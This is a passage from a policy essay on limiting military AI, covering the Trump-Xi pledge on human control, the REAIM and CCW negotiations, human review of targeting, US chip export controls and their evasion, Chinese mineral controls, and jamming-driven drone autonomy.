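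Neither government has published a text of the understanding, a definition of "major" or a means of checking compliance. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither has explained how the understanding will work. The opening strikes on Iran would surely count as major, but a patrol by a single autonomous submarine might not, even though the submarine could start a war by sinking a cruiser. A rule for major operations could therefore miss some of the accidents most likely to cause escalation.

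Bessent also said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries, meaning that their rivalry over AI would not undermine it. If he is right, each side probably wants a person to decide whether it goes to war, whatever the other does, and the promise adds little to the restraint they would have shown anyway. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December and could agree on a text then.

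### The responsible-AI summits

Larger groups of states have also tried to agree on principles. The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023, and both the United States and China endorsed its declaration. More than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the next declaration in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not.

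Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an explanation by Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang. Jin thinks the United States feared that rules would slow its deployment and reduce its lead. He writes that China found the principles vague, worried that they would favour countries already ahead, and wanted to stay free to develop and deploy military AI while it caught up.

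Beijing Daily is a Communist Party newspaper, so Jin is not a neutral judge of American motives. His account of China's reasons is more informative, because he admits that China had something to lose. He also describes a prisoner's dilemma that both countries face. Military AI is secret and hard to verify, so each country fears that it will follow the rules while the other breaks them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, used the same phrase about the summit, saying that governments were caught between wanting responsible restrictions and not wanting to limit themselves compared with their adversaries.

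The summits' record only partly fits that explanation. The United States endorsed the Seoul declaration even though China did not, so it was not simply copying China. Its refusal in 2026 came after Trump had replaced Biden and Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to remove barriers to AI, so the change of government explains the refusal at least as well as China's conduct does. The declarations were also not legally binding, so a government that refuses to endorse one may be less worried about a rival that cheats than about criticism at home or from allies when it does what it already plans to do.

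At A Coruña, the head of China's delegation said that his country would continue to develop military AI and would not enter an arms race. The promise not to enter an arms race does not depend on what rivals do. It is also almost impossible to break, because China can describe any increase in its forces as meeting its own security needs.

### The CCW conference of November 2026

The most ambitious attempt to bind rivals to the same rules took place in Geneva, where the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met from 16 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority supported a more modest plan to finish by 2028. But the CCW decides by consensus,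 so any member could block either plan.

Løvold, writing in a publication of the advocacy group Lex International, describes how the text changed. By Thursday evening, some delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument". At around 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

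The final mandate asks states "to elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The legal news service Jurist reports that the CCW's group of government experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and that states will then decide whether to make it legally binding.

The mandate goes slightly further than the previous one, which asked the experts to "consider and formulate" a "set of elements of an instrument", according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2025). They are now supposed to produce the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but acknowledged that others might see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate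 binding rules.

Russia argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and that humanitarian concerns must be balanced against states' defence interests. According to Hiebert, a Russian diplomat told the UN in 2023 that human control was the priority for many delegations but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty and proposed taking five years. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text. But Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, says diplomats accused Russia of deliberate delay and thought the Americans were looking for a compromise. The American delegation mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control that week, but the discussion did not noticeably reduce the United States' reluctance to accept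 binding rules.

China and Ukraine both said they supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. China may have risked little by saying so, because its 2022 definition would leave most autonomous weapons legal and because it could expect Russia to prevent a quick agreement.

Ukraine's position is more surprising because Russian jamming in their war gives it a strong reason to use autonomous drones. It could still benefit from a protocol that also bound Russia, and its drone makers mostly leave the final decision to a person. But its willingness to join a treaty alongside Russia doesn't mean it would give up autonomous weapons while Russia kept them.

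European support also had limits. Bot Mutiny lists European and NATO states among those willing to consider a protocol, but it also names Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Japan and South Korea among the countries that resisted a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding negotiations or were open to them, though being open to negotiations is a much weaker commitment than being ready to give up a weapon.

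The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as Løvold recommends, so that Russia and the United States could not veto it. Campaigners did this with landmines in the 1990s. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined it. Their decision is unusually direct evidence that a dangerous rival's refusal to accept a limit can lead other states to abandon it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia could face the same problem among Russia's neighbours.

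Reliability also came up in the CCW talks. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes an earlier meeting at which some participants complained that a draft had lost agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation wanted to prohibit systems that are unpredictable or do not allow meaningful human control. Some governments therefore treated doubts about the technology as a reason for limits, but they could not get a binding rule adopted.

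Armies do not yet seem to have deployed autonomous weapons on a large scale. Activists told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that drones able to strike independently were in use in some conflicts but not widely. Technical limits are a simpler explanation than restraint where automatic targeting still misses most camouflaged vehicles, though restraint is possible. If deployment rises quickly as the software improves, that would suggest the promises had done little to limit it.

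### When a person is involved but can't review

A state can easily satisfy a rule requiring human involvement by having an officer approve each target after 20 seconds, without seeing the evidence behind it. In experiments, people often accept wrong advice from a machine when they can't check it, so the rule may change who is blamed for a bad strike more than it changes what the weapon hits. It might also make deployment easier, because the government can truthfully tell voters and allies that a human made the decision.

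The strength of the rule depends on how much review it requires. The American military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, according to media investigations cited by the Guardian and relayed in Bot Mutiny. If each review took 20 seconds, six officers working without a break could approve them all. If each took six and a half minutes, the time needed to catch 90 per cent of errors in the earlier illustration, the military would need about 108 officers on duty at any moment, or more than 300 over three shifts a day.

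Defenders of human control answer that weak review is a reason to make the rule stricter, not to give up on human control. The ICRC and others therefore ask for "meaningful" control, which they say requires a reviewer to have enough time and information to reach a judgement and the authority to say no. The calculation partly supports them. A large military could afford a few hundred officers, although it might struggle to find enough people with the right skills. A smaller army would have to accept fewer strikes, which would limit its use of AI.

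They can also point out that a rule requiring approval for every attack has consequences even if the reviewer is careless. A drone that has lost its radio link can't receive approval, so it would have to hold its fire. The Harpy could not legally attack a radar that nobody had approved as a target. An enemy could then stop such weapons by jamming them, a serious disadvantage that explains why armies resist this version of the rule more than a vague promise of human involvement.

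Another defence is that a named officer can be questioned and punished after a bad strike, which gives that officer a reason to be careful. This works only if the officer had a fair chance to spot the mistake. Otherwise the officer takes the blame for the pace and software that commanders chose, and the commanders have little reason to change them.

The defenders' reply is convincing for a rule that specifies what review must involve, but governments have not yet agreed to such a rule. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" judgement without setting a minimum time for review. The Lima statement does not specify what information a president should have before ordering a nuclear strike, and the Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent describes it, requires only that a person be involved. The experts who meet in Geneva in 2027 could propose staffing levels, or records of how long each review took.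 Inspectors could check such records more easily than a drone's software, if states agreed to share the records.

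## Restrictions that states impose on each other

A state can restrict a rival's military AI without the rival's consent if it controls something the rival's weapons depend on, such as a factory, a mineral or a radio frequency. For example, it can refuse to sell the rival chips or jam the rival's drones, and neither measure requires inspectors. The experts who meet in Geneva, by contrast, cannot bind a state without its consent.

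### The American controls on chips

Advanced AI runs on chips that do many calculations at once, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to send the most powerful of these chips to China. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, so the controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology. The rules also restricted the equipment China needs to make advanced chips itself.

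The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls on military grounds. Its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) stated that China used advanced computing to produce weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and improve its autonomous military systems. The text of the rule in the Federal Register (2022) gave examples of those systems' uses, including radar and jamming. Because the same chip can be used to train a shopping app or a targeting program, the United States restricts sales to nearly all Chinese companies to keep the chips from the Chinese army.

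The rules have loosened as well as tightened. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exports of each chip model to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Sales for military use remain forbidden.

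The November 2026 rule covers chips that never enter China. ByteDance and Alibaba had been training models on American chips in third countries, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. A data centre in any country now needs a licence for its advanced chips if it gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H200s. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked sites, according to Morrison Foerster. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence.

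The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk that someone will divert them. American-owned buyers there are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

The data-centre threshold is low enough to cover the training of a leading model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, about 2.7 times the limit. Military jobs can be much smaller. In May 2025 a Chinese military laboratory asked for 16 H100 chips, about 2 per cent of the limit. American rules on military users still apply to a job of that size, but they can be enforced only if someone notices it.

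### What happened to Chinese military AI

In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, Georgetown University researchers McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests, including the laboratory's, in Chinese military documents from 2023 to 2026. They think access to American computing will probably strengthen China's military AI, but acknowledge that the documents don't show how much American hardware the military uses. A request also doesn't prove that anybody delivered the chips.

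WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) provides better evidence of purchases. The company, which sells data on Chinese businesses, examined more than 3,800 procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Nvidia's A100, which the United States barred from China in October 2022, appears in 177 of them. Some of those purchases may predate the ban, but the H100, which could not legally be sold there without a licence after that date, appears in 58. The largest contract documented, worth about $55 million, was for 474 linked computers at a military university that had been on an American blacklist since 2015.

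WireScreen also found failed tenders and shortages, so the controls did hinder purchases. Buyers adapted by using shell companies or putting American chips inside Chinese-branded servers. One branch of the military signed a contract worth about $2.8 million to rent time on chips in a commercial data centre in China. The rental involves no shipment for American customs officers to stop, and the November rule on overseas data centres doesn't cover it either.

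Purchases continued in 2026. A blacklisted university with close ties to the military bought H200s in October, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). Small orders are especially hard to police. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a Chinese research academy that obtained a contract for just four A100s for a communications platform.

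The evidence that China's military has moved to Chinese chips is mixed. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, examined several hundred tenders and saw contractors shifting towards Chinese hardware. Reuters (2025) could not confirm this shift. Its own review found demand for chips from the Chinese company Huawei and continuing demand for Nvidia's, but could not tell whether the Nvidia chips already in use had been stockpiled before the controls. A year later, a US congressional commission concluded that the military still wanted Nvidia chips for AI weapons because Chinese ones lagged behind (reported in AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs*, 2026).

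China's military can also benefit from American chips without owning any, by using models that Chinese companies develop with them. McFaul and Bresnick found it asking for systems built on commercial Chinese models, including a DeepSeek model to command groups of uncrewed vehicles. They argue that if the controls slow China's AI companies, they will slow the military too. This is plausible, but only for future models. Once a company has released a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, the military can run it on whatever chips it has.

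Chip shortages may make a system less safe as well as delay it. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* cites Chinese military researchers who value DeepSeek because it needs less computing power and can run on Huawei's chips. Some of them warn that models compact enough for small autonomous platforms reason less well and sometimes assign targets too aggressively. An army short of chips might therefore field a worse model instead of waiting for a better one, which would raise p, the chance that control fails in the two-state illustration.

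None of these studies identifies a Chinese weapon that the controls kept out of service. However, they mostly examine what the military tried to buy, so they could miss a system that engineers abandoned for lack of computing power before the military issued a tender. The clearest effects are higher costs and more trouble for buyers.

By late 2026, China itself was restricting imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that in August, Chinese companies had American permission to buy up to about 100,000 each but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November, around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). Nvidia announced that month that it had stopped shipping the chips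 but did not explain why. China was accepting a shortage of chips to reduce its future dependence on the United States.

### Drone parts and rare earths

China has similar power over cheaper goods. Its factories make most of the world's small drones, along with their motors, batteries and cameras. They also make about nine-tenths of the strongest permanent magnets, which contain rare earth metals and go into drone motors.

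Since September 2023 China has required licences to export certain drones and parts, including some engines and infrared cameras, and has banned the export of other civilian drones for military use. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began requiring licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. In October it announced controls on five more rare earths, on some advanced batteries, and on foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Foreign armed forces would generally get no licence. The rule on foreign products resembles the American one on chips, since both let a government control goods made in a third country.

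Trump and Xi agreed to a truce on 30 October 2025. China suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026 and a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November 2026. But China kept the April licensing system and a ban on selling goods with both civilian and military uses to the American military, so the truce helped carmakers more than arms manufacturers.

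Both suspensions were due to end in the same month the United States issued its data-centre rule. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures to that rule on 17 November. Minerals would be an obvious choice. Even a suspended control can change behaviour, because a company choosing a magnet supplier for the next ten years must consider that the control might return. The Pentagon had already responded to the risk in July 2025, when it agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

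### Skydio's batteries

The case of Skydio, an American drone maker, shows how much such a restriction can affect systems that armed forces use. Its drones carry cameras, not weapons, and use AI to avoid obstacles and follow objects. The US Army uses them for reconnaissance, and by late 2024 Skydio had sent more than 1,000 to Ukraine.

On 10 October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio and two other American companies over arms sales to Taiwan. Skydio said its only customer in Taiwan was the fire service. It built its drones in California but bought their batteries from China, and the sanctions cut off the supply. Three weeks later its chief executive, Adam Bry, told customers that they would get only one battery with each drone, and that he didn't expect new suppliers until the following spring.

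A drone with one battery instead of three is still useful, and its AI works equally well, but it spends less time in the air. Skydio's X10 flies for up to 40 minutes. If a battery took 80 minutes to recharge, a team with three batteries could keep the drone flying almost continuously, while a team with one could fly it only a third of the time.

The rationing affected new deliveries, so units that already had spare batteries could keep flying as before. The military effect is hard to judge because there is no public count of missions cancelled for lack of a battery. Russian jamming may have done more damage. Bry acknowledged in 2024 that Skydio's earlier model had not done well at the front in Ukraine, and other American drones had the same reputation.

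China sanctioned Skydio to punish its sales to Taiwan, not to limit AI. The only condition Skydio could meet to become an acceptable customer was to stay out of Taiwan. In March 2025 China also banned Chinese companies from selling goods with military uses to Skydio. The truce that autumn covered measures China had taken since 4 March 2025, so it applied to this ban but not to the original sanctions. The sanctions gave other drone makers a reason to find a battery supplier outside China.

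### Jamming, decoys and deception

Armies can also restrict each other's weapons in combat. A jammer drowns out the radio signals between a drone and its operator, or the signals from navigation satellites. Spoofing sends false satellite signals that make a drone misjudge its position. Decoys and camouflage mislead both a weapon's sensors and the people monitoring those sensors.

On 26 November 2024, Ukraine's air force reported that Russia had launched 188 drones overnight. It said it had shot down 76 and lost track of another 95, and it attributed the lost drones mainly to electronic warfare. The true effect of electronic warfare was probably smaller, because Russia mixes its attack drones with cheap decoys that carry no explosives and may run out of fuel.

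Jamming also made the Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers itself by satellite, ineffective. The Washington Post reported in 2024, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, that the shell's hit rate eventually fell below 10 per cent and that Ukraine stopped using it. Ukraine has kept using small piloted attack drones, although they fail nearly as often. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of these drones failed to reach their targets, partly because of jamming. Yet small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed.

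Price explains much of the difference. An Excalibur costs around $100,000, while a small attack drone may cost $500, so an army can lose four out of five drones and still consider them a bargain. Countermeasures that waste a weapon limit its use only if it is expensive or scarce.

These weapons don't need AI to find a target, and armies publish very little about how often AI-guided weapons fail in combat. Simple tricks can defeat image recognition. Russia laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers, and in 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the US military's Central Command, said that many image-recognition models have trouble identifying a plane covered in tyres. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes a test in which a robot that had spent days learning to detect people failed to detect any of the eight US Marines who tried to reach it. Two somersaulted towards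 it, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree.

Tricks like these stop working once engineers retrain the software on the new images, so the defender has to keep inventing new ones. They are most dangerous in the first days of a war, before anyone has collected examples. Decoys can fool people too. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of an American rocket launcher, and Russian forces fired at least ten cruise missiles at them after seeing them through drones.

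A decoy that wastes a missile reduces the benefit of deploying a weapon (g in the illustration), while deception that sends the weapon towards a school or a friendly unit raises p. A commander who expects the weapon to be misdirected has a much stronger reason to hold back than one who expects decoys. But an enemy usually does not want to cause such strikes, except perhaps on the troops of the weapon's owner.

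### How jamming encourages autonomy

A drone that can guide itself to a target can continue its attack without a radio link. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate of Ukrainian attack drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Those figures come from people close to the programmes, and the best crews with ordinary drones had success rates above the 10–20 per cent range. Even half of the reported improvement would give an army a strong reason to adopt autonomous guidance.

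At the midpoints of these ranges, an army needs almost seven ordinary drones for each hit (a 15 per cent hit rate), or 1.3 drones with autonomous guidance (75 per cent). If an ordinary drone costs $500, a hit costs about $3,300. Adding autonomous guidance would save money as long as the improved drone cost less than $2,500, five times the original price. That limit rises as the enemy buys more jammers.

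Most of these drones are not autonomous weapons in the sense used here, because a person still chooses the target. The operator picks out a vehicle on the screen and locks on, and the drone steers itself for the last few hundred metres, where jamming is usually strongest. Once jamming has cut the link, the operator can't call off the attack if a civilian car drives up.

A drone that loses contact well before it reaches a target has to find one by itself or turn back. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in June 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for targets and choose among them. It navigated partly by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. Its computer used an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small module for robots, on a Chinese-made circuit board. Sanctions should have kept that module out of Russia. American restrictions on chip exports to China would hardly have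 affected it, because they cover far more powerful chips.

According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese researchers are also interested in running models directly on drones and boats, so that the craft can keep working when jamming cuts them off from a distant data centre.

Armies can also resist jamming without making their drones autonomous. Both Russia and Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, sometimes for more than 10 kilometres. The cable carries video and commands without radio, so the operator keeps full control until impact. It also adds weight, can snag or break, and would be useless for a large swarm or a flight of several hundred kilometres. The heavy use of these drones suggests that commanders care more about a reliable link than about autonomy itself.

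Jamming can therefore limit deployment only where a weapon needs a communication link that has no substitute. A law requiring a person to approve every attack would create that situation, so states would find it easier to accept if it let approval be sent by cable or given before launch.

### Whether denial can serve as arms control

Supporters of chip controls can argue that denying a rival chips leaves more time to agree on rules. If the rival needs three more years to field an autonomous weapon, diplomats have three more years to negotiate a limit before its army depends on the weapon. David Feith told Congress in June 2026 that the best Chinese chips were much less capable than American ones and falling further behind, partly because of the controls. Gregory Allen, who helped to develop AI weapons at the Pentagon, thinks advanced American chips could help China to threaten US military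 superiority (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*).

Both arguments are for keeping an American lead, not for restraining both sides. A lead can even remove one of the leader's reasons for restraint. In the repeated game, each state holds back because the other could deploy in return, and a rival without chips can't credibly threaten to do that.

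Opponents of export controls reply that they speed up the target's self-sufficiency. In testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan described China's effort to produce nearly every major part of the chip supply chain at home, and its laboratories' work to get more out of limited computing power. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls are not the only cause. But they gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei even when its chips were worse, and those purchases fund the development of better chips. Similarly, American investment in rare earths has followed China's controls on them.

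The objection about distrust is harder to measure. A government that believes its rival wants to keep it weak will suspect that arms control has the same purpose, as Chinese officials reportedly did at the A Coruña summit. Such a government may refuse to negotiate until it has caught up. Still, Trump and Xi reached their understanding on human involvement one or two days after the data-centre rule took effect, so restrictions don't always prevent talks.

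Invented figures can illustrate how the two effects compare. Suppose a rival will deploy a weapon in two years, and each year before then brings a 5 per cent chance of agreeing on a limit. The chance of an agreement before deployment is about 10 per cent. If denial delays deployment to five years and the yearly chance stays the same, the overall chance rises to about 23 per cent. But if the resulting distrust cuts the yearly chance to 2 per cent, the overall chance is again about 10 per cent, so denial has not made an agreement more likely. It would still have delayed the weapon by three years, which could matter a great deal if a war began in that time.

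A state limits its use of a capability when it decides to use less of what it has, whereas a missing part only delays the capability. Skydio would ship more batteries as soon as it had them, because its customers had never decided to fly less. A Chinese unit that can't get chips for a targeting system will presumably install the system once they arrive. Ukraine, however, limited its use of a shell when it stopped firing it even though it still could, and better guidance could end that limit. Observers can distinguish a delay from a limit by watching what a state does when the missing part becomes available, but nobody outside China can yet do this for most Chinese military AI.

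A supplier that has been denying chips to a rival could try to limit the rival's military use of AI by offering chips in return for a promise about how its army will use AI. The H200 licences already forbid military use, though the seller has little ability to check what happens inside a Chinese data centre. The buyer's government would also have to want the chips, and Beijing has been turning away chips that Chinese companies want to buy.
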